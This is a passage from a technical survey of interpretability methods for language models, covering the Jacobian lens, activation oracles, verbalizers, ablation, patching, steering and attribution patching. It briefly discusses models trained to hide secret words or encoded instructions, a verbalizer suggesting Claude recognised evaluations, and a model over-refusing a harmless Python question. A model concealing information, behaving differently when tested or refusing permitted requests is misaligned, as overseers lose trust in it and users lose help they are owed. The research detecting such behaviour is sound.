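W_U is the matrix that produces the logits, and norm is the final normalisation. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_l and so assumes a direction means the same thing at every layer. Suppose the final-layer direction for "spider" is (1,0), and the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. An activation of (0,3) then makes the model more likely to output "spider". The logit lens gives this activation a score of 0 for "spider", while the J-lens gives it a score of 3.

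The J-lens also gives every token a direction, v = J_lᵀu, where u is the token's direction at the final layer. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small push along v raises the token's score more, on average over contexts, than an equal push in any other direction. Researchers can use v as a ready-made probe by taking its dot product with an activation.

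There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough J-lens directions could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form with positive weights. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active above chance. Together they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than random directions did.

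### Swaps and ablations in the J-space

To test whether J-lens directions affect a model's output, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in its activations. They measured how much of each concept's direction an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8 before this swap and 6 after it.

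On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. If the "ant" direction contained some of the "6" direction, both swaps should work at the same depth.

The same swap can redirect several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across four categories of concept, only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept's J-lens direction was weak before the swap, as with small numbers. The model may represent these concepts in directions that don't match any single token.

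Other behaviours bypassed the J-space. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the model broke lines at the right width, which requires counting characters, no numbers appeared in the readout and swapping number directions didn't move the break. When the researchers asked for the character count, numbers appeared and swaps changed the answer. An empty readout therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a piece of information or isn't using it.

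The researchers also ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly dropped, but performance on translation and summarisation fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

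The lens also has practical limits. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the method causes this. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it splits "prompt injection" into two words. It also doesn't show how the words in a readout relate to each other.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many brain processes can read. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports as evidence that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from and writing to them as ordinary patterns do.

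In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but have reservations about this interpretation. They note that the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing and largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain information in the brain. They also say that 25 active concepts is a lot compared with the three or four items human working memory holds, though later tests suggested that only about six unrelated concepts fit in the J-space at once.

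In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long question whether the J-space is a single system. Some attention heads preferentially copy J-space content between tokens, but the evidence is based on averages, which would look the same if each head copied only fragments. They add that a workspace wouldn't settle whether a model is conscious. For anyone using the lens to find causal features, the doubt about unity matters most, because it means a successful swap for one concept may be weak evidence about another.

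### Activation oracles

A J-lens readout is a list of words that someone still has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question they give it includes placeholder tokens. After an early layer, they add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

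h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Scaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept activations from different layers. It also discards v's original length, so the oracle's input preserves the proportions of different features but not their absolute strength.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The correct answer was always known from the text.

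The harder test was to recover information that wasn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that followed encoded instructions without revealing them, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from such modified models, so it generalised to them.

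Tests are harder to interpret when the answer can be inferred from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and bases its answer on that text. Given an activation from "My landlord won't fix the damp", an oracle could reconstruct the sentence and conclude that the user rents their home. The answer would be right even if the target model had never drawn that conclusion.

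### Activation verbalizers

A question can also suggest an answer. An activation verbalizer avoids this by describing an activation without being asked about anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalizers for several Claude models together with a second model, the reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the description alone. For an activation h and a description z, training minimises the average of

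‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

This works like an SAE with a passage of text in place of the list of latents. Both models start as copies of the target and first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that improve the reconstruction. During this stage, the share of variance explained rose from about 30–40% to 60–80%.

The loss does not require the description to be true. A description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better.

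To check whether their descriptions contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also ran a causal test. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and at the end of that line the verbalizer described a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description can therefore pick out something the output depends on, though imprecisely.

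### Why descriptions contain invented details

The descriptions also included false claims. One was that a text on Korean history mentioned a particular royal chronicle. Claims about the general topic were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

A likely reason is that a false detail can still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and found that removing true ones worsened the reconstruction most, but removing false ones related to the topic worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. The wrong chronicle still points to Korean history, so the training reward may do little to discourage the error.

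Errors can also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, which *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes can end up in a description. Oracles can also draw on the wording of the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

Researchers can't directly check a claim about what the model suspected, as they can a claim about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim indirectly. Their verbalizer suggested more often during evaluations than in ordinary use that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. It tended to suggest this less often when they made the evaluation prompts more realistic. This supports comparing how often such descriptions appear in different conditions, but not taking any single description literally.

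Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to make the process easier to check. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction, which people can inspect. The method recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. It seems less suited to finding secrets, which may never appear in the text.

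### What each readout can establish

Suppose the model refused to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because it represented the request as violent. A well-controlled probe for violence could show this representation was present at the end of the prompt, if the researcher thought to look for it. The J-lens might list "murder" without anyone suggesting it. An oracle asked whether the user is planning violence might answer yes partly because of the question, so an unprompted mention of violence by a verbalizer would be stronger evidence.

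None of the four would establish what caused the refusal. The J-lens comes closest because its directions are based on effects on the output, but those effects are averaged over other prompts. The researcher would still need to do a swap or an ablation on this prompt.

Compute also affects the choice. A linear probe needs one dot product per activation, so it can run on all of a model's traffic. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is practical only for selected passages.

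| Readout | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activation contains easily readable information about a named concept | Whether the probe reads a surface cue, and whether the model uses the information |
| MLP or attention probe | The information is recoverable by a more complex calculation or from several tokens | Whether the model or the probe did the calculation |
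| Jacobian lens | The activation contains a direction that usually promotes a certain word | Its effect on this prompt, and concepts without a single-token name |
| Activation oracle | A hypothesis, which is stronger if the answer can't be inferred from the text | Whether the oracle read the answer, inferred it or invented it |
| Activation verbalizer | A theme worth testing, especially if it recurs across tokens | Specific details, and which part of the activation produced them |

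## Testing cause by changing activations

Suppose a probe and a verbalizer both suggest that a model represented "How do I kill a Python process?" as violent before refusing to answer it. To test whether the refusal depended on this representation, researchers change the representation while the model runs and measure the refusal again. They can remove the representation, replace it with its value from another run, or add more of it. These interventions answer different questions, and each can fail in known ways.

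### Removing a feature

Ablation means removing a feature or component, or replacing its value with a reference value. If a feature has direction d, of length 1, its strength in an activation h is the dot product h · d. Ablation changes the activation to

h′ = h − (h · d − r)d

where r is the reference value. In zero ablation, r is 0. In mean ablation, r is the feature's average over a dataset, and in resample ablation it is the feature's value on another input.

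Suppose the feature's strength is 11 on this prompt, 10 on average, and 9 on a similar prompt that the model answers. Zero ablation lowers it by 11, mean ablation by 1, and resample ablation by 2. If later layers rely on a roughly constant value of 10, zero ablation may badly damage the model even though the feature is barely stronger on this prompt than on average.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But if a feature is +5 for singular nouns and −5 for plural ones, its mean is 0, a value that no noun produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and co-workers that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations it could actually produce, which is the main reason to resample instead.

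Researchers can ablate an SAE latent with strength z and decoder direction d by subtracting zd from the activation. Removing everything along d would also remove part of any other latent whose direction overlaps with d. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent, so that reconstruction error would not affect the comparison.

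If ablation weakens the refusal, the refusal depended on the feature having its original value instead of the reference value. If the refusal stays the same, the feature may be irrelevant, or something else in the model may have produced the same effect.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher needs two prompts that line up token by token, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which the model refuses, and "How do I stop a Python process?", which it answers. The run that shows the behaviour being studied is the clean run, and the other is the corrupted run. The researcher records the activations in both runs, then repeats one run, replacing a chosen activation with its value from the other. The later layers then compute as usual.

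Restoring, also called denoising, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model then refuses to answer the question about stopping a process, the activation was sufficient to restore the refusal. Damaging, or noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the refusal disappears, the clean activation was necessary for it.

Researchers often express the result of restoring as a share of the gap between the two runs:

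recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, if the metric is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, restored attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, and a single head in layer 9 had a recovery of 1.02. Other heads also had positive recoveries, and one had a strongly negative recovery, so the scores are not shares of a whole, and a score near 1 does not mean that one head accounts for the entire effect.

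Patching corrupted activations into a clean run can also identify different components than patching clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Replacing activations in the clean run with activations from random words shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary. But restoring them one at a time in the corrupted run identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already reflects both words, while restoring the head's output supplies only "Nobel", and the neuron also needs "Peace".

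As with the Colosseum prompts, patching in either direction finds only components that respond differently to the two prompts. Some earlier work made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the token embeddings, but Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a second prompt instead. They note that the noise method is sensitive to its settings, and that a model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak.

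### When two features do the same job

Suppose the strength of a behaviour depends on two features, u and v, which both equal 1. If the strength is max(u, v), setting either feature to 0 leaves it at 1, so neither feature appears to matter, yet setting both to 0 removes the behaviour. If the strength is u × v, setting either feature to 0 reduces it from 1 to 0, so the two effects sum to 2 even though the original strength was only 1.

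| Output | Effect of removing one feature | Sum of the two single removals | Effect of removing both | Effect of restoring one after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(u,v) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u × v | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (u + v)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The effects add up correctly only in the last row, where each feature contributes separately. With max(u,v), removing either feature alone has no effect, but restoring either one does. With u × v, only removal has an effect. A researcher who runs only one of these tests could therefore wrongly rule out both features.

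Researchers also learn little about a feature's share of the behaviour by removing it alone. If the "kill" latent and a "violence" latent can each trigger a refusal, the researcher has to remove both to see that either matters. Testing every pair among 50 candidates takes 1,225 runs per prompt, and testing larger groups takes far more. It takes fewer runs to remove all the candidates at once, and then restore them one at a time if the behaviour disappears.

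Ablating a group of latents may still not change the model's answer. Munigety trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and found latents that responded to particular names. Ablation had a specific effect, lowering the model's preference for the matching name by about 0.7 logits, but the average margin between the right and wrong names was 3.73. When fifteen of the latents were ablated at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. The fifteen explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, so other latents probably carried information about the names too. The study shows how a feature can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it, though it is one researcher's work on a small model, and accuracy is a crude metric when the margin is large.

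### Path patching and self-repair

Patching a component affects everything downstream of it, whereas path patching changes only what one component passes to another. To test the path from a head A to a later component B, the researcher computes what B would receive if only A's output came from the other run. B then gets this altered input, while every other component still gets A's original output.

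For example, suppose that removing A lowers a logit by 3. A might contribute all 3 through B, or it might contribute 2 directly and 1 through B. Ordinary patching of A can't distinguish these cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output lowers the logit by 0 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

Path patching also helps with self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that normally contributes little starts copying the name instead. A backup may not appear on a list of active features until another component fails, whereas both features in max(u,v) are active from the start.

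When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components can make up for part of its lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study by McGrath and co-workers, who named this the Hydra effect and found that the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 logits lowers the final score by only 0.6, because later components add 1.4. If the researcher holds the later components at their original outputs, the score falls by the full 2. This larger drop is the head's direct effect, meaning what it contributed on this prompt, while the drop of 0.6 is its total effect, meaning what the model would lose without it.

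Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups compensate only partly, so ablating an important component usually still has some effect. But a small effect is weak evidence that the component did little. For safety work, the total effect may matter more, because anyone removing a behaviour needs to know whether backups will restore it.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and lets the model continue:

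h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If adding a "violence" direction makes the model refuse harmless questions, the direction is enough to cause refusals at that strength. But as with the "code error" feature, this doesn't show that the direction caused the original refusal.

Steering also assumes that the same change to the activations has a similar effect in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues tested this for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. They removed a given latent wherever it was active and recorded how every logit changed. If a latent worked like a steering direction, these changes would be consistent across contexts. Such consistency was rare in all three types of SAE they tried.

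The result partly depended on the task. In one task, the model had to find an earlier sequence of random words and copy the word that came after it. Latents linked to this kind of task mostly had scattered effects, as expected if they help copy whatever word the context supplies. Latents linked to facts about countries had more regular effects, but these usually spanned several directions. The comparison is uneven because the copying and rule-following tasks yielded at most 108 latents in any SAE, while the facts yielded more than a thousand. Still, a latent can be a cause in every context without pushing the output in a consistent direction, so a failed steering experiment doesn't rule out a causal role.

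### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Researchers may also have a theory about the algorithm a model uses. For example, the model might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones, noting whether to carry, and then adding the tens. Causal abstraction tests such a theory by checking whether the model and the algorithm respond to the same intervention in the same way.

In the algorithm, 35 + 48 requires a carry and gives 83. Replacing the carry value with the one from 21 + 14, which has no carry, changes the answer to 73. If the model implements this algorithm, it should contain something that represents the carry, and replacing that part's activations on 35 + 48 with its activations on 21 + 14 should also change the answer from 83 to 73. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

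The carry may not correspond to a single neuron, so Atticus Geiger and co-workers developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for it in other directions. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions to use for the variable. DAS then learns a rotation of the activation space. For each pair of prompts, it rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotates the result back and lets the model finish. Training adjusts the rotation until the model gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible, and the researcher measures accuracy on pairs left out of training. With one dimension, the swap is

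h′ = h₁ + (h₂ · d − h₁ · d)d

where h₁ is the activation being changed and h₂ is the one supplying the new value.

Using a rotation assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible mapping can replace the rotation, a network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task. They assumed that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can in principle lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.

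The reason is that a flexible enough mapping can work like a lookup table. If each prompt produces a different activation, the mapping can identify both prompts, compute the algorithm's answer and find an activation that makes the network output it. The mapping then does the calculation, so its success is not evidence of how the network does it.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned. In a version of the John-and-Mary task, a non-linear mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm with small trained models that had never learned the task. A simpler task is to decide whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. The relevant variables had seemed harder to find in the third layer of a small network when the mappings were linear, but this difference between layers disappeared with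 non-linear mappings.

However, the non-linear mapping failed when the test prompts used names absent from training, so testing on new kinds of input can expose a mapping that has memorised its answers. Linear mappings also followed the model's progress more closely, reaching near-perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default, though they can also mislead.

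### Patches that activate a dormant route

A successful swap along a direction may seem to show that the direction normally carries the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that it may not. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

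The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference over both units by adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which carries the input.

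Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. On the John-and-Mary task, they used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction representing the order of the names. Earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP. Patching along the best direction cut the logit difference between the names by 46.7% on average, but patching the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. At least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

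Patching along a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference. The reduction was still 127.5% after the ignored part of the direction was removed.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a direction that carries the signal. In the three-unit network, that direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

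But this result depends on the remainder's reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction's remainder differs only in length, so after rescaling it also passes. So we can't tell from this small network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the network's distinction between real and misleading directions artificial, because rotating the hidden units would swap the directions' roles.

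The disagreement about GPT-2 is more important. Wu and colleagues note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's chosen name only 4.2% of the time. They consider the search a failure because swaps in their own study of another model, Alpaca, succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy hides partial effects, and that three components with an effect this large would together reliably change the answer.

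Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine feature can have a part that the next matrix ignores, so failing the test doesn't prove that the feature is an illusion. The comparison with the whole MLP is better evidence. If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, replacing all of its activation should have moved the answer in the same direction as the smaller patch. Two parts of the MLP could carry the order and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require.

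### Mappings that join unrelated features

The dormant route is a special case of a broader problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear mapping can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They trained a mapping to make a noun's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, so that "The woman next to the counter" would take "are". A competent model has no reason to compute this rule, because English doesn't follow it, but swapping activations along the learned direction in Pythia 1B still had a strong effect on the verb.

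They found the same problem with the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers had considered a plausible variable. To see what the mapping had done, they moved activations around its two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's answers. Prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. When they repeated the test with real agreement between singular nouns and singular verbs, each prompt's activations already lay in the region that produced that prompt's answer.

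They then removed the plane. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The swap could control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without the plane. Sutter et al. acknowledge that later layers may have compensated, citing McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda.

The researchers used a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, and they know of no other work that uses it. Ordinary rotations had weaker effects on both tasks. The researchers also proved that rotations can have the same problem, though only under stricter conditions. Interchange accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model uses a variable, and an ablation is a sensible second test.

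### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can produce an activation that the model would never compute on its own. In the three-unit network, the hidden values always have the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) is impossible without a patch. Makelov and colleagues similarly found that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 pushed the MLP's output outside its usual distribution, so the later layers received inputs unlike any from training.

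Departures from ordinary activations don't always matter. Sutter and colleagues report that Grant and co-workers distinguish harmless departures, which use directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate routes the model doesn't normally use. Before interpreting an effect, researchers can compare the changed activation with a large sample of ordinary ones. They should check its length, its strength along the chosen direction and its distance from the nearest real activations. Checking each coordinate separately is not enough, because values that are each ordinary may never occur together.

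Patching in real values avoids the most obvious problems, but *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the rest of a corrupted run. An activation can also pass every range check and still produce misleading results. The joined directions in *Parasite Features* could move an activation to a place that the model naturally reaches from different prompts.

### Controls

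Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so researchers need to know how much of an effect is specific to the feature. The usual control is to repeat the intervention with random directions. For steering, this means adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. For ablation, removing a random direction can be too weak a control. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it hardly changes anything. A fairer control subtracts a random vector as long as the one the ablation removed.

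Removing another active latent of similar strength is a stricter control than removing a random direction, because the model is more likely to use that latent's direction. For patching, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends copying unrelated states between the runs as a control. The control should also repeat the search. If the researcher tested 500 latents and kept the one with the largest effect, that effect should be compared with the largest effect among 500 random directions.

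A second control is to vary the size of the intervention. Suppose a "violence" feature ranges from 0 to 8 in ordinary text and has a strength of 3 on the Python question. The researcher can set it to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and measure the refusal each time. A steady decline is good evidence that the feature contributed at its ordinary strength. If the refusal changes only when the feature reaches −40, the result is little evidence about what caused the original refusal. If the refusal stays the same from 3 to 0, the feature could still matter, because another feature may be redundant with it or the metric may be too coarse, so it is worth repeating the test with the other candidates removed.

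The effects of very large steering strengths are especially hard to interpret because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. If the original activation has length 100 and the added vector has length 1,000, rescaling the sum back to 100 shrinks the original content to about a tenth. The model's answer may then change because later layers receive only a weak signal from the question.

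Researchers should also repeat the intervention on prompts they didn't use to find the feature, because a feature that still activates on new prompts may have less effect on the output. Munigety's name latents kept responding to the right names on some new kinds of prompt, but their effect on the output became much weaker.

Finally, the intervention may have side effects on unrelated tasks. If removing the "violence" feature stops the refusal but also makes the model fail general-knowledge questions, the intervention may have damaged the model. The RAVEL dataset, which Hoang and colleagues used, includes a more precise version of this test. Swapping the country feature from Tokyo into Paris should change the model's answer about Paris's country to Japan, but not its answers about the city's language and continent. If the continent also changes to Asia, the feature may still be a cause of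 the original answer, but its label is too narrow.

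## Estimating the causal effect of many features with gradients

Exact interventions take at least one model run per feature, which is manageable for fifty candidates but not for every latent in a model. Suppose a researcher has an SAE for each of 40 layers, each with 100 latents active per token, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Ablating each active latent separately takes 4 million runs. At 50 runs per second, that is about 22 hours for one prompt and three months for 100 prompts. The numbers are even larger for neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model.

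Researchers therefore estimate all the effects first, using gradients, and keep the exact tests for the features that look important.

### From a slope to an estimated effect

A gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope measures how fast the metric changes when one number inside the model changes slightly. Backpropagation, which developers use to train models, computes the slope for every activation in a single backward pass from the output to the first layer.

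Suppose an intervention changes an activation from h to h + δ. A Taylor expansion writes the new value of the metric m as

m(h + δ) = m(h) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where g is the gradient of m at h. H, called the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. If δ is small, the later terms are tiny, and dropping them leaves

estimated effect = g · δ

Ablating a latent changes its strength from z to a reference value r, so δ is (r − z)d, where d is the latent's decoder direction. The estimate becomes

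attribution = (g · d) × (r − z)

This is the slope of the metric along the latent's direction, multiplied by the change in the latent's strength.

This example compares two latents on the same prompt, with the model's loss (minus the log-probability of the correct next token) as the metric. The first latent is 2.0 above its mean, and the loss has a slope of −0.4 along its direction. Ablating the latent to its mean changes its strength by −2.0, so the estimated effect is −0.4 × −2.0 = 0.8. A rise of 0.8 in the loss cuts the token's probability to about 45% of its original value. The second latent is 5.0 above its mean, but the loss has a slope of only −0.01 along its direction. The estimated effect of ablating it is therefore 0.05, which would leave the token with about 95% of its original probability. The first latent's estimated effect is sixteen times as large, even though that latent is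 closer to its mean.

The method is called attribution patching when the reference values come from a second prompt. It takes one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations, plus one backward pass. These three passes are enough to score every latent, because all the latents in a layer share the same g and differ only in d and r − z. With only one prompt, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) sets r to 0. It also scores the SAE's reconstruction error in the same way as the latents. A high score for the error suggests that something outside the dictionary affects the behaviour.

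The choice of reference affects which latents can get a nonzero score. With r = 0, a latent that is inactive on the prompt always scores 0. If r comes from a second prompt, a latent that is active only on that second prompt can also get a nonzero score, which matters if its absence from the first prompt helped to cause the behaviour.

Attribution uses the same kind of slopes as the Jacobian lens, but computes them on the prompt being studied. If researchers average the scores over many prompts, opposite effects can cancel out, as they can in the lens. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging.

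### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from h to h + δ. This assumption fails for the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is steep near 0 and almost flat at 6, and the resulting error is called saturation. Suppose the metric is σ(x), where x is a feature's strength, and we change x from 6 to a reference value of 0. The slope at 6 is 0.00247, so the estimated size of the change is 0.00247 × 6 = 0.015. The true size is σ(6) − σ(0) = 0.498, more than thirty times as large.

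Saturation is common in attention. An attention head compares a vector called a query at one token with a vector called a key at each earlier token, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. If the head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the slope is close to zero, even though replacing the key could redirect the head completely. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. In Pythia 12B, this removed most of the cases where attribution patching had missed an important query or key.

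Kramár and colleagues also found that the gradient estimate can miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose that removing a component lowers a logit by 3 directly, but later components add back 2.5, so the true effect is −0.5. If the gradient overstates the compensation by 20%, it comes to 3.0, and the estimated effect is 0. Self-repair makes such near-cancellation plausible in real models. To reduce the problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. A component whose effects cancel in the full calculation will usually get a high score in at least one of these passes.

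### Integrated gradients

Another way to deal with saturation is to measure the slope at several points between the original activation and the changed one. Integrated gradients uses the average:

estimated effect = δ · (average of g at points between h and h + δ)

For the sigmoid, we can split the range from 0 to 6 into three equal parts and take the slope at each midpoint. The slopes at 1, 3 and 5 are 0.197, 0.045 and 0.007. Their average is about 0.083, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 6, gives 0.497, almost exactly the true change. As the number of points grows, the estimate converges to the exact effect, if only the feature in question changes.

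That condition makes the method require a lot of computation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate that applying it to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, with 10 points per head, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and that a single task would take about 25 days on one GPU.

Most researchers use a version that needs less compute because it changes all components together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common form, which averages the gradient at m points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. This scores all components with only m backward passes, but it doesn't estimate the effect of ablating one component alone. In the earlier example, the behaviour's strength is u × v, and both features equal 1. Removing u alone lowers the strength by 1. If u and v shrink together, the slope for u falls from 1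 to 0 and averages 0.5, so the method gives each feature an effect of 0.5. The two effects sum to the correct total, and this may be a sensible way to divide credit. A disagreement with exact patching therefore isn't always an error.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, takes as little compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with values from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining the outputs of neural networks (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). Like the gradient calculation, layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, but it treats some quantities as constants, including the divisor in layer normalisation and part of the MLP's activation function.

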